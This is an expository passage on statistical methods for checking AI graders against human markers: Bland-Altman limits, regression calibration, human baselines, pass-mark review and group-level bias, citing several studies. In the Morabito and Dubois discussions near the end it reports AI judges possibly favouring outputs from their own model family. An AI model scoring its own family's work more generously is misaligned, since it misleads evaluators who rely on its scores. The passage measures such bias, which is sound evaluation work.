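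Hopkins went further, arguing that researchers should use regression instead of the Bland-Altman plot in validity studies. He repeated the argument in *A Socratic Dialogue on Comparison of Measures* (Hopkins, 2010) and added that limits of agreement are too strict. If the tolerance is a fifth of the standard deviation between people, a measurement needs a correlation of at least 0.995 to pass. His objection is to a strict tolerance, though, and a researcher who needs less precision can choose a wider one.

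Much of the criticism of Hopkins concerns how he calibrated the instrument. He used least squares, which is usually taught as requiring a predictor without error, and his instrument had a lot of error. Cesana and Antonelli call his calibration non-standard and would have used Deming regression, which allows for error in both measurements. They are also surprised that the calibrated instrument has only about three-quarters of the criterion's variance, which makes it look more precise than the measurement used to calibrate it. But a smaller variance does not mean greater precision, since a grader that gave every script the same mark would have no variance. On the point about error, Hopkins replies that his simulation had error in both measurements and still predicted the criterion without bias. He is right if the aim is to predict the mark a human would give, because the calibration rule only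 has to work with AI marks as they are, errors included.

Ludbrook, whom Hopkins criticised in 2004, later recommended least-products regression, which treats the two measurements equally, in *Linear regression analysis for comparing two measurers or methods of measurement* (2010). Its slope is the ratio of their standard deviations, so using it to calibrate an AI grader is the same as matching the mean and spread of the AI's marks to those of the human's. This removes the slope from the plot because the two sets of marks are then equally spread, but the limits of agreement are slightly wider than with least squares.

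In *Confidence in Altman-Bland plots*, also from 2010, Ludbrook objected to researchers drawing horizontal limits without checking for a trend. He advised them to regress the differences on the averages first and, if the slope differs from zero and the scatter is even, to draw the limits around the sloping line. This advice is sensible for two raw measurements with similar amounts of error, but after least-squares calibration it would lead researchers to diagnose a fault that does not exist.

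Batterham (2004) reviewed Hopkins's paper in *Commentary on Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses* and agreed that the slope is almost inevitable after least-squares calibration, unless the range of values is very large compared with the errors. He tried the spreadsheet with true values that had a standard deviation of 30 and errors of only 5 and 1, and the slope disappeared. The formula gives an expected correlation of about −0.08 in this case, which is too small to see. But he was not ready to call the plot redundant. He thought much of the argument came from confusing three tasks: converting one measurement into another, comparing two methods when neither is the standard, and comparing a method with a gold standard.

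A calibration rule converts AI marks into predicted human marks, so the most useful horizontal axis for checking it is the calibrated AI mark. On that axis the plot should be flat, apart from chance, and a trend is evidence that the rule needs changing. For raw scores, the average of the AI and human marks is still a reasonable axis, although unequal noise in the two sets of marks can tilt the plot or hide a real trend.

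### Reading the limits as a prediction interval

The slope does not make the limits of agreement wrong, because they are the same whichever score is on the horizontal axis. The limits assume a constant mean difference, and after a correct least-squares calibration the mean difference is constant across AI marks.

For this kind of problem, Bland recommends the prediction intervals he used for the two lung tests, which give a range around each predicted value. In *How do I compare methods of measurement*, he explains that limits of agreement do not apply when two methods use different units, because nobody could replace one reading with the other. A raw AI mark may be on the same nominal scale as a human mark, but converting it with a regression line treats it like a reading in different units.

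Prediction intervals and limits of agreement are often nearly identical. For 100 simulated pairs of measurements, Bland and Altman found that the prediction interval extended an average of 2.85 units on either side of the prediction, while the limits of agreement were −2.92 to +2.80. In the hypothetical exam with r = 0.8, both are ±3.5 marks if the calibration set is large. A teacher who sees a calibrated AI mark of 13 can expect the human mark to be between about 9.5 and 16.5.

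Sloping limits drawn against the average would be slightly narrower in this exam, at ±3.3 marks around the line. But the average includes the human mark, which the teacher doesn't have. If the spread of the differences changes with the level of the work, the researcher can still use the two-regression method described earlier, with the calibrated AI mark in place of the average.

### A test for the calibration

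Researchers can check calibration directly with Hopkins's regression. They regress the human scores on the calibrated AI scores, using work that was not used to fit the rule, and look for a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The work must be new because a least-squares line gives exactly those values on the calibration set by construction.

A slope below 1 means the calibrated marks are still too spread out for predicting human marks, and a slope above 1 means they are too bunched. In the exam, a slope of 0.9 would make the AI about half a mark too high for a script it placed two standard deviations above its average. Whether half a mark matters depends on the tolerance. The fitted line can serve as the new calibration rule. Hopkins suggests comparing the scatter around it with the original scatter to see whether the instrument has become noisier. A teacher could run the same check after a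 provider updates its model.

The test needs a reasonable number of scripts. At r = 0.8, the 95% confidence interval for the slope is about ±0.37 with 20 test scripts and ±0.15 with 100. The calibration line is also uncertain, so with 100 scripts in each of the calibration and test sets, slopes between about 0.8 and 1.2 are consistent with a sound procedure. The intercept is less informative because it is the predicted human mark for an AI mark of zero, which is usually far from the mark of any real script. If the average mark is 12, the intercept is uncertain by ±1.8 marks with 100 scripts, while the height of the line at the average mark is uncertain by only ±0.4. A better check is how far the line is from the line of equality over the range of marks the AI gives.

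The target of 1 applies only to scores calibrated by least squares. When Bland and Altman simulated two unbiased but noisy measurements, they got a slope of 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.94), which was below 1 because of random error in the predictor. They criticise a published comparison of body-fat measurements for treating a slope of 0.85 as proof that one machine read too low in lean women and too high in fat ones. Similarly, if a researcher matches an AI's marks to the human mean and spread, the slope should be about r.

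The regression and the plot can even point in opposite directions. This table shows what happens in the exam, where the human marks have a standard deviation of 3 and r is 0.8, if the AI's marks have different spreads:

| SD of AI marks | Correlation of difference with average | Slope of human marks on AI marks | Effect of least-squares calibration on AI marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | +0.44 | 0.60 | Narrows the spread |
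| 3.0 | 0 | 0.80 | Narrows the spread |
| 2.7 | −0.17 | 0.89 | Narrows the spread |
| 2.4 | −0.35 | 1.00 | No change |
| 1.8 | −0.66 | 1.33 | Widens the spread |

The AI's marks have a standard deviation of 2.7. The rule that best predicts the human marks would produce marks that are even less spread out, even though the downward trend suggests that the AI's marks are already too close together.

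The slope also depends on how researchers choose the test scripts. If they use human marks to pick extra weak and strong scripts, and this doubles the variance of the human marks, the expected slope rises from 1 to 1.22 even though the calibration is correct. Picking scripts by their AI marks does not have this effect.

### What happens to very good and very poor work

The downward slope reflects a real effect on students' marks, even though it is a misleading test of calibration. Suppose the exam average is 12. Scripts the human gave 18 get an average of 15.8 from the calibrated AI, and scripts the human gave 6 get an average of 8.2. In general, the AI's mark is on average a fraction r² of the way from the exam average to the human mark, which is 64% here.

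The AI's predictions can be unbiased and still produce a slope. When the AI gives 16, the human marks average 16, but when the human gives 16, the AI's marks average 14.6. The AI misses some of what makes the best scripts good, so it gives many of them the same middling marks as ordinary scripts. If the marks follow a normal distribution, the human gives 18 or more to about 1 script in 44, and the calibrated AI to about 1 in 160. A teacher who checked the human marks for scripts with a given AI mark would find no bias, even though the strongest students would on average get lower marks from the AI than from the human.

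Part of this gap comes from errors in the human marks, and that share grows as the marks get noisier. Some scripts get 18 because the grader was generous, and a second human would on average mark them lower. If human errors have a standard deviation of 1 mark and are unrelated to the AI's, the AI would fall short of error-free marks by 28% of their distance from the average, compared with 36% for the actual human marks.

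Raw AI marks can also disagree with human marks at the extremes of the scale, and low correlation may again be part of the reason. *Comparing English Essay Scoring*, presented in April 2026, compared human scores with those from ChatGPT-4o and Google's open model Gemma3-12B on 1,244 English essays by non-native speakers from a Cambridge corpus. The correlation for ChatGPT-4o was 0.58, and a Bland-Altman analysis found systematic discrepancies, particularly at the extremes. Calibration could not be expected to remove them, because at r = 0.58 an essay that human raters scored two standard deviations above average would get a calibrated score only 0.7 standard deviations above average, on average.

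Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found the same pattern when ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria. The models tended to give weaker essays higher marks than the human had, and stronger essays lower marks. Bunching is probably one cause. The models' marks varied significantly less than the human ones, which is good evidence of bunching because it doesn't depend on the choice of axis. The way the essays were selected is probably another cause. Each essay had only one human marker, and Kay and colleagues used that person's mark to choose essays that covered the range. Some of the highest and lowest marks would have been partly luck, so any second marker, human or AI, would tend to give those essays marks closer to the middle.

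The evidence from optometry is much more limited. In *Performance of ChatGPT on optometry and vision science exam questions*, Yoshioka, Honson and colleagues (2025) had one human and three OpenAI models grade eight answers that GPT-3.5 had written to a question about choosing spectacles. The models broadly agreed with the human on the better answers but gave the weaker ones higher marks than the human did. Yoshioka and colleagues suggest that training models to avoid harming people may make them less likely to give low marks, but they did not test this.

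The ranges of marks suggest that the three models did not all behave in the same way:

| Grader | Lowest mark (%) | Median (%) | Highest mark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 45 | 62.5 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70 | 77.5 | 90 |
| GPT-4 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| o1 | 60 | 75 | 100 |

GPT-3.5's lowest mark was 25 points above the human's lowest, but its highest was only 5 points above the human's highest, which fits a tendency to avoid low marks. Both ends of o1's range were 15 points higher than the human's, which looks more like a similar upward shift on every answer. Subtracting a constant could correct o1's marks but would leave GPT-3.5's range too narrow. Eight answers are too few to establish either pattern.

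## How much of the disagreement comes from the human graders?

A human grader may give the same script a different mark on a different day, so part of the gap between an AI grader and a human reference comes from the human. Bland and Altman's 1986 paper discussed this as repeatability, which is how closely a method agrees with itself when it measures the same thing again. Poor repeatability in either method limits how well the two can agree, so even a perfect new method will disagree with a noisy established one.

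Suppose a human's marks vary randomly around the mark each script deserves, with a standard deviation of 2. An AI that always gave the deserved mark would still have limits of agreement of ±3.9 with that human. Two such humans would have limits of ±5.5 with each other, because both add errors. An exam board that required limits within ±3 marks would reject both the AI and the human graders, even though the AI made no errors.

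To measure repeatability, Bland and Altman had each of their 17 people blow into each breathing meter twice. The differences between the two readings had a standard deviation of 21.6 litres per minute for the large meter and 28.2 for the mini meter. Each difference contains two errors, so the error variance of a single reading is half the variance of the differences, or about 233 for the large meter and 398 for the mini. Alone, these errors would give limits of agreement between the meters of about ±50 litres per minute. The actual limits were ±78, so the errors explain about 42% of the variance of the differences between the meters. The rest arose because the gap between the meters varied from person to person.

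The equivalent in grading is for a human to mark the same scripts again without remembering the first marks. Bland and Altman warned that repeats are no use for this if knowing the first result affects the second. Most grading studies use a second human instead, so the disagreement they measure combines each grader's inconsistency with real differences of opinion between the graders.

### The human-human baseline

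The human-human baseline is the agreement between two human graders, calculated in the same way as for the AI. If an exam board lets any one of its examiners decide a mark, this baseline shows how much disagreement it already accepts.

The humans and the AI must have used the same scale and graded the same work, because examiners who rarely differ on short factual answers may differ widely on essays. The number of graders must also match, which is easier to overlook. Averaging two humans' marks cancels out some of their errors, so an AI or another human will usually agree better with the average than with either human alone. If similar graders with independent errors correlate at 0.50 with one another, each would correlate at about 0.58 with the average of two others and 0.65 with the average of five.

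Kim and colleagues give the same warning about their own results. On "quality", for example, one of their five criteria, the two instructors' scores were essentially unrelated, with an intraclass correlation of −0.04, but the AI's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.54 with the instructors' average. An AI that follows one of two unrelated graders will still correlate with their average, so this result does not mean that the AI found a standard of quality that the instructors shared.

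### From an averaged reference to a single human

When only two humans have graded the work, a simple identity converts agreement with their average into agreement with one of them. Call their marks H1 and H2, and their average M. For every script:

AI − H1 = (AI − M) + (H2 − H1)/2

AI − H2 = (AI − M) − (H2 − H1)/2

The variance of a sum is the two variances plus twice the covariance. Here the covariance has the same size in both lines but opposite signs, so it cancels when we average them:

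[Var(AI − H1) + Var(AI − H2)] ÷ 2 = Var(AI − M) + Var(H1 − H2) ÷ 4

This is exact for any set of scores, whether or not they follow a normal distribution. We can check it on all 930 answers in the three-course study, before calibration:

| Comparison | Mean difference | Limits of agreement | Variance of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI − instructor 1 | +0.23 | −4.36 to +4.81 | 5.46 |
| AI − instructor 2 | −0.43 | −4.76 to +3.91 | 4.88 |
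| AI − instructors' average | −0.10 | −4.25 to +4.05 | 4.47 |
| Instructor 1 − instructor 2 | −0.65 | −3.93 to +2.63 | 2.80 |

The first two variances average 5.17, which equals 4.47 + 2.80/4.

After calibration, the AI's limits of agreement with the instructors' average were about ±3.2 marks around the mean difference, compared with ±3.3 between the instructors themselves. This comparison favors the AI because averaging the instructors' marks reduces their noise. Adding a quarter of the variance of the differences between instructors (2.80/4) to the AI's calibrated variance of 2.74 gives 3.44. The AI's limits against a single instructor are therefore about ±3.6, or 11% wider than the limits between instructors.

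The human-human figure comes from the full sample of 930 answers, while the calibrated AI figure comes from the test set of about 279. The test answers were randomly selected from each course, so the instructors probably disagreed about them roughly as much as they did across the full sample. Sampling error in the ratio of the two figures is roughly 8% either way, so the AI's limits could be almost as narrow as the human-human limits or nearly a fifth wider.

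The AI's scores were also adjusted with a fitted line, while the instructors' marks were not. The published correlations and intraclass correlations imply that instructor 2's marks had a larger standard deviation than instructor 1's (3.0 against 2.5). Predicting each instructor's marks from the other's with a least-squares line would narrow the human-human limits to about ±3.0. Fitting the AI's scores to a single instructor's marks in the same way gives limits of about ±3.6, which is 18% wider. Both figures use the full sample.

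The identity also helps estimate how much of the disagreement comes from the instructors. If their errors are independent and about the same size, each instructor has an error variance of 1.40 and their average has an error variance of 0.70. Instructor error then accounts for about a quarter of the variance in the differences between the calibrated AI and the instructors' average, and about 40% of the variance in the differences between the AI and one instructor.

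Even a perfect grader would have limits of ±1.6 marks against this average, slightly outside the illustrative tolerance of 1.5. Against a single instructor, its limits would be ±2.3, and against the average of four such instructors, ±1.2. An averaged reference is worth having, as long as its limits aren't compared with those between two individual human graders.

### Averaging several AI runs

The AI's marks may also vary, with a language model giving the same script 13 marks on one run and 15 on the next. Averaging several runs cancels out some of this variation and narrows the limits of agreement, but those limits describe the averaged score. They are too narrow for a school that will run the AI only once per script.

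Bland and Altman gave a correction for two measurements by each method:

corrected SD = √(s_D² + s₁²/4 + s₂²/4)

Here s_D is the standard deviation of the differences between the two methods' averages, while s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the differences between repeats for each method. For the breathing meters, the correction raises s_D from 33.2 to 37.7, close to the 38.8 from single readings. Multiplying s_D by √2 would give 47.0, which is too high because averaging reduces only the repeat error, not the other disagreement between the meters.

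Bland later acknowledged a mistake in this part of the paper, in *Correction to section "Measuring agreement using repeated measurements" in Bland and Altman*. The fraction is a quarter if the researcher uses the standard deviation of the differences between repeats, and a half if the researcher uses the standard deviation of single measurements around an item's own average.

In grading, it is common to repeat only the AI's scores. With m runs per script, the variance for a single run is:

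single-run variance = variance using the average of m runs + w² × (1 − 1/m)

where w is the standard deviation of single runs around a script's long-run average. Suppose the average of five runs differs from the human mark with a standard deviation of 1.8, and w is 1 mark. The single-run variance is 3.24 + 0.8 = 4.04, so the limits widen from ±3.5 to ±3.9. If the school will also average five runs, it should use ±3.5.

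Treating three runs on each of 100 scripts as 300 separate scripts ignores the correlation between runs on the same script and can make the limits of agreement too narrow. Brousseau et al. (2026) note that statisticians have adapted the limits to allow for this correlation.

### Giving a human the same test

With three or more human graders, researchers can hold one out, compare that person with the average or median of the others, and repeat this for each grader. They can then compare the AI's agreement with human agreement measured in nearly the same way.

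In one of the three datasets in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), nine computer science students had rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.28 between the language model Mistral Large and the students' median, but only 0.23 among the students, so the model appeared to agree with the students better than they agreed with each other. When each student was instead compared with the median of the other eight, alpha rose to 0.40 and the model no longer appeared to do better, though the difference between 0.40 and 0.28 was not statistically significant.

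He and colleagues made nine such comparisons across the three datasets, using the best model from each original study. The held-out human had higher agreement than the model in all nine. Three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) did not consistently improve on the older ones. Two systems that combine several AI ratings scored above the held-out student on code readability, at 0.52 and 0.46, but these differences were not significant.

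He and colleagues also found that studying only the work that humans disagree about can be misleading. On summaries of code that had received three different human scores for content, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the median far better than the humans agreed with one another. But when they replaced the AI with one of the human raters and used the other two to pick the disputed summaries, that human had a similar lead. Choosing items because two people disagree makes those two look unreliable next to anyone else. An exam board that tested an AI only on scripts its examiners had disputed would have the same problem.

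The language model in *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* did better. The human ratings came from four observers and from the actors who had played the patients, whom the researchers counted together as a fifth source. They compared each human source with the average of the other four, and the model with the average of all five. The model's correlation of 0.76 was the third highest of the six, within the human range of 0.63 to 0.83, and its average error was the lowest.

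The extra source in the model's reference gave it a small advantage. The study also compares the model with the four observers alone, the same reference used for the actors, and this removes that advantage. The model's correlation was then 0.72 and the actors' was 0.68. A bigger concern is that the researchers used these same ratings to choose the model from ten set-ups, partly for its low error, which partly explains why it ranked first on error. They also rescaled every human source to a common range beforehand, which removes much of the difference between generous and harsh raters. The results therefore provide little information about how far apart two raters' original scores would be.

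An averaged reference is most misleading when the humans disagree. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compares how two clinically trained experts and two language models scored 60 AI replies to people in distress. The experts had a weighted kappa of only 0.40 with each other on how far a reply endorsed the person's view of events, while the models reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the experts' average. Chi and colleagues warn against concluding that the models outperformed the experts. We would expect a third expert similar to the first two to score just under 0.5 against the average, so averaging explains only part of the gap. But the confidence interval for the experts' agreement runs from 0.04 to 0.64, so the rest could be chance. The experts agreed at 0.80 on how soothing a reply was, and both models scored lower than that, even against the averaged reference.

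### Which humans?

The right human comparison also depends on who would otherwise do the grading. Dev and colleagues compared an autograder with non-experts, measuring both against expert grades. Three administrative assistants graded 47 school essays after some training, and three research assistants with little biology background graded 48 biology answers. On the essays, the non-experts' average error was 16% of the scale, and the autograder's was 3 percentage points lower, a statistically significant difference. On biology, the non-experts' average error was 14%, and the autograder's was 1.5 points lower, which was not significant.

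Dev and colleagues compared both the autograder and the non-experts with the experts' average grades, so the averaging did not favour either. They had also chosen the autograder for its results on two other sets of tasks, which makes it less likely that they picked one that happened to do well on these tasks. They describe the comparison as a small pilot, and three people per task cannot represent non-experts in general. The comparison supports using an autograder where the alternative is an untrained grader, but it does not show whether the autograder agrees with experts as well as another expert would.

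Panels of human graders can also differ so much that an AI agrees moderately with one and hardly at all with another. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated on four criteria. Scores from one language model, a version of Qwen2.5, correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Larger models in the same family generally agreed better with the experts, but none agreed with the crowdworkers.

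Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four, so they were not answering at random, and a human-human baseline would have suggested that they were a sound reference. But the experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model did. The crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on which news article was being summarised and hardly at all on which system had written the summary, whereas the experts' ratings differed between systems.

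The experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores in the second, while the crowdworkers rated once, anonymously. The difference between their ratings could come from the procedure as well as the people. Narayanan does not conclude that the experts were right or that crowdworkers are poor raters.

Calibration cannot make panels like these agree. The correlation with the crowdworkers' ratings is only about 0.04, so a least-squares line fitted to them would give nearly every summary the crowdworkers' average score. A line fitted to the experts' ratings would keep much more of the variation between summaries. Each line would have a mean difference of zero from the panel it was fitted to, so the mean difference is no reason to prefer one line over the other.

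Smaller disagreements also carry over into the calibrated marks. In the three-course study, instructor 2 gave 0.65 marks more than instructor 1 on average. An AI calibrated to the average of their marks would be about 0.33 marks too generous by instructor 1's standard and 0.33 too harsh by instructor 2's. Calibration lines fitted separately to each instructor's marks would have different slopes, roughly 0.54 for instructor 1 and 0.68 for instructor 2. For an answer that the AI scored 4 marks above its own average, calibrating to instructor 2 instead of instructor 1 would raise the final mark by about 1.2 out of 15.

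Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) argue in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* that calibration needs a stable human target. Three people and two language models evaluated 242 customer-service conversations with AI voice agents. One measure was the number of turns an agent took to recover from an error. For one group of telecom conversations, the three people reported averages of 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0 turns. GPT-5's average works out at about 0.64, so its scores would need multiplying by 2.1, 7.6 or 3.2, depending on which person's average they had to match. Singh and colleagues recommend clearer instructions for the human graders as well as calibration.

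The humans were much more consistent about whether the agent asked for confirmation before an irreversible action, such as cancelling an order. In telecom, all three humans averaged between 0.79 and 1.00, while both models averaged about 0.2. Human inconsistency cannot explain a gap that large. Singh and colleagues consider this measure well suited to calibration, but they measured agreement only on averages over many conversations. A correction could bring the models' average up to the humans' even if the models and humans faulted different conversations.

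## When do wide limits matter: single grades, pass marks or group averages?

Limits of agreement describe differences between graders on single pieces of work. For some uses they are the wrong figure to check, although *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* (2026), a statistical review, treats a small bias and narrow limits as signs of good agreement.

In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, the AI could give a single student two marks too many out of 20. Over a class of 60, the individual errors mostly cancel, so the class average would be too high by only the mean difference of 0.68 marks, give or take about 0.2. If the teacher only wants to compare this year's class with last year's, the 0.68 cancels too, as long as the AI overmarked by the same amount in both years.

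### Single grades

For single grades, the limits of agreement have to fit inside the tolerance. In the hypothetical exam, the differences after least-squares calibration had a standard deviation of 1.8 marks, which gives limits of ±3.5. The AI would meet a tolerance of 4 marks but not one of 3, although about 90% of its marks would be within 3 of the human's.

The 95% level is a convention, and in a large exam many students fall outside the limits. With 10,000 candidates, about 500 would get an AI mark more than 3.5 marks away from the human one. An exam board that finds this unacceptable can use 99% limits, which change the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.58 and come to ±4.6 marks here. These limits depend more on the assumption of a normal distribution, because they describe its tails.

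### Pass marks

With a pass mark, a 5-mark difference doesn't matter if both graders pass the script, but half a mark can change the result near the boundary. Suppose the pass mark is 14 and the calibrated AI gives a script 15. If the calibration is sound, human marks for such scripts average 15, with a standard deviation of 1.8. The human fails a script that gets less than 14, which is more than 1 ÷ 1.8 = 0.56 standard deviations below the average. If the human marks are normally distributed, that happens to 29% of these scripts.

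| AI mark above the pass mark by | Chance that the human mark is below it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 4 | 1% |

The calculation treats marks as continuous. If humans award only whole marks, a fail means 13 or less, so the effective boundary is 13.5 and the 29% falls to about 20%.

Because the risk falls so quickly with distance, human review does most good near the pass mark. The exam average is 12 and the calibrated AI marks have a standard deviation of 2.4, so the AI and the human would disagree about passing on roughly 16% of all scripts. This is what happens if a human re-marks only the scripts that the AI placed close to 14:

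| Scripts reviewed | Share of all scripts | Share of disagreements caught | Disagreements left, as a share of all scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 mark | 23% | 58% | 7% |
| Within 2 marks | 45% | 86% | 2% |
| Within 3 marks | 64% | 97% | 0.5% |

A random check of 45% of scripts would catch only 45% of the disagreements. The three-course study also found that disagreement about whether an answer met a threshold was more common for answers close to it.

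The number of passes needs a separate check. After least-squares calibration, the AI would pass 20% of scripts in this exam, while the human passes 25%. Matching the mean and spread of the AI's grades to the human's would give the right proportion.

Targeted review stops being selective when boundaries are close together relative to the errors. The middle classes of a UK degree are 10 marks wide, so every script in them is within 5 marks of a boundary. The errors published by Corsi and colleagues imply that the differences between Claude's marks and human marks had a standard deviation of about 7 marks at Cambridge and Nottingham and 10 at Manchester Metropolitan. With a standard deviation of 7, even a script that the human puts in the exact middle of a class has nearly an even chance of being put in a different class by Claude. The best AI method at each university matched the human class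 on 63% of assignments at Cambridge, 57% at Nottingham and 37% at Manchester Metropolitan.

The largest errors were at the ends of the scale. On average, the AI marks were 11.6 too high for work that humans had marked below 50, and 11.9 too low for first-class work. Sorting the work by human mark accounts for some of this, but the AI marks also varied less than the human marks, with standard deviations 46% to 83% as large.

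### Averages over many scripts

If the errors on different scripts are independent, the standard deviation of their average over n scripts is s/√n. With s = 1.8, this is 0.36 marks for 25 scripts and 0.18 for 100. The AI and human averages for 100 scripts would usually be within 0.35 marks of each other, even though the two marks for one script could be 3.5 apart.

Errors are often correlated. Suppose the 100 scores are for ten answers to each of ten questions, and the AI misapplies the rubric on some questions. If errors on the same question have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large as it would be with independent errors, and the standard deviation rises from 0.18 to 0.30.

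A bias shared by every script does not shrink at all. With a shared bias of b, the typical error of the average is:

typical error = √(b² + s²/n)

If b is 0.3 marks, this is 0.35 for 100 scripts and still 0.30 for 10,000. The confidence interval for the average keeps narrowing as scripts are added, so a larger study can produce a narrower interval around an average that is just as wrong. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, had a language model score answers to 4,961 prompts from users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. In 50 repetitions, none of the 95% confidence intervals from its uncalibrated scores contained the reference value, which came from GPT-5 and not from people.

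Calibration removes most of a shared bias but adds a small new one. A correction estimated from 100 human-scored scripts has a standard error of 0.18 marks, and any error in the correction affects every script marked afterwards equally. Marking another 10,000 scripts with the AI will not reduce that error. Landesberg and Narayan found that uncertainty about the calibration made up about 90% of the variance of their final estimates when 5% of the answers had reference scores.

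If AI graders make the same mistakes, averaging their marks helps less than averaging over scripts. The three models that Corsi and colleagues tested all erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected from independent errors. After allowing for the human mark, the models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.78. At a correlation of 0.76, averaging three equally accurate models reduces the spread of these errors by only 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent.

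### Bias that differs between groups

Evaluators often want to know whether one AI system is better than another, or whether a new way of working improves people's output. They compare the average scores of two groups, and the error in the gap is:

error in the gap = mean difference in group 1 − mean difference in group 2

When two group averages are compared, a grading bias cancels out if it is the same for both groups, but creates a false difference if it is not. A mean difference of zero over the pooled data does not rule this out. Suppose two AI systems give equally good answers, and the AI grader is 0.5 marks too generous to one and 0.5 too harsh to the other. The pooled mean difference is zero, but the systems' average AI scores differ by one mark. With 100 answers from each system and AI scores with a standard deviation of 2.4, a standard test would find this false difference significant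 more than four times in five.

Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, found a large error of this kind. The study compared raw output from Ghidra, a program that reconstructs readable code from compiled software, with versions that a language model tidied up. Claude Haiku 4.5 and one human rated the usefulness of 20 pairs from 1 to 5. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people complete three tasks with GPT or Claude models. GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5, and human raters scored a sample.

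| Groups compared | Mean difference, first group | Mean difference, second group | Gap in human scores | Gap in AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidied and raw code | +0.50 | −1.70 | 1.25 | 3.45 |
| GPT and Claude outputs | +0.33 | +0.15 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

In the code study, the AI and the human mostly agreed about which version was better, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77. But the AI's gap between the tidied and raw code was 2.8 times as large as the human's, mainly because it rated the raw code much lower. Adding 0.60 to every AI score would bring the pooled mean difference from −0.60 to zero. The AI's scores would then average 1.10 above the human's for the tidied code and 1.10 below for the raw code, and its gap would stay at 3.45.

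Asjad does not conclude that the AI was wrong. The human was a volunteer with no reverse engineering experience, whose repeat ratings differed by nearly a point on average. Still, the AI's gap was larger on 17 of the 20 pairs and on all four rating criteria, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

The evidence from Morabito and colleagues is weaker. The judge's extra generosity to GPT outputs was 0.18 points (p = 0.07), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.02 to +0.38. That range includes both no favouritism and an effect three times the lead that humans gave GPT. Favouritism would not be surprising, since GPT-5 was also one of the models under test.

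Morabito and colleagues correctly argue that such a bias would not affect their main results. They wanted to know whether output quality depended on a model's capability and on how they had described it to users. Each combination of capability and description had equal numbers of GPT and Claude users, so a bias towards one family cancels out. Adding a term for model family left the effects of capability and description unchanged. The bias would not cancel out in a comparison of GPT and Claude based on the same scores.

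Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, checked whether AI grading bias differed between groups in a field experiment with 388 employees of the retailer Gap. Pairs of employees wrote a business plan with Microsoft's AI assistant, either following a set procedure or working as they liked. GPT-4o-mini scored the plans out of 22 and rated the procedure group's plans 5.0 points lower on average. On a sample of these plans and of a second, individual task, its scores were 4.9 points higher than those of human raters, a difference far too large for grading individuals. But the AI-human difference did not vary significantly between the experimental groups (p = 0.18 for the plans and 0.12 for the other task), and they conclude that grading error did not distort the effects.

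That conclusion is too strong, because only 61 documents had complete ratings from two humans, or about 15 for each combination of task and group. If the differences had a standard deviation of 4 points, the confidence interval for the difference in bias between the two groups would extend about 3 points either way, more than half the size of the reported effect.

Plan length may also have biased the AI's scores more for one group than the other. The scores rose with length (rank correlation 0.65), and the pairs who worked freely wrote 740 words on average, against 454 for the others. Adjusting for length cut the effect from 5.0 points to 3.3. This may overcorrect, since some of the longer plans were probably better. The human scores also showed an effect in the same direction as the AI's.

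Calibration can distort the gap between class averages. In the hypothetical exam, suppose the human marks average 13 in one class and 11 in another, and the AI responds to differences between classes the same way it responds to differences between scripts. If the human marks contain no random error, the raw AI marks would show a gap of about 2.1. Least-squares calibration would shrink it to 1.3, because differences in the calibrated marks are only r², or 64%, as large as those in the human marks. Least-squares calibration is therefore a poor choice for comparing the classes, even though it gives the narrowest limits for individual students.

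### Estimating grader effects with a regression

Dubois and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, propose estimating a grader's bias in the same regression that compares the AI systems. Each score is one observation, labelled with the grader who gave it and the system that wrote the answer. The regression is an ordered logistic one, which suits scores limited to whole numbers from 1 to 10. It places each answer on a continuous hidden scale, and cutpoints divide that scale into the ten possible scores. In the basic version, an answer's position on the hidden scale is:

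φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × system

Here grader is +1 for the AI and −1 for the human, and system is +1 for system A and −1 for system B. These values are two apart, so the AI-human difference is 2β₁ and the difference between the systems is 2β₂, both in log-odds. If 2β₁ is −0.5, an answer with a 50% chance of getting a score of at least 8 from the human has a 38% chance of getting that score or higher from the AI.

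This version assumes that the AI is equally harsh on both systems. To test that, Dubois and colleagues add a separate term for each combination of grader and system, so the evaluator can compare the AI-human difference for system A with the one for system B, as in the formula for the error in the gap. In their example, two AI graders each tended to favour the system from their own family, but the intervals overlapped too much for a firm conclusion. With several human and AI graders, a further version estimates the average leniency of each type as well as each grader's own leniency. This separates a general difference between AI and human graders from the effect of one unusually harsh grader.

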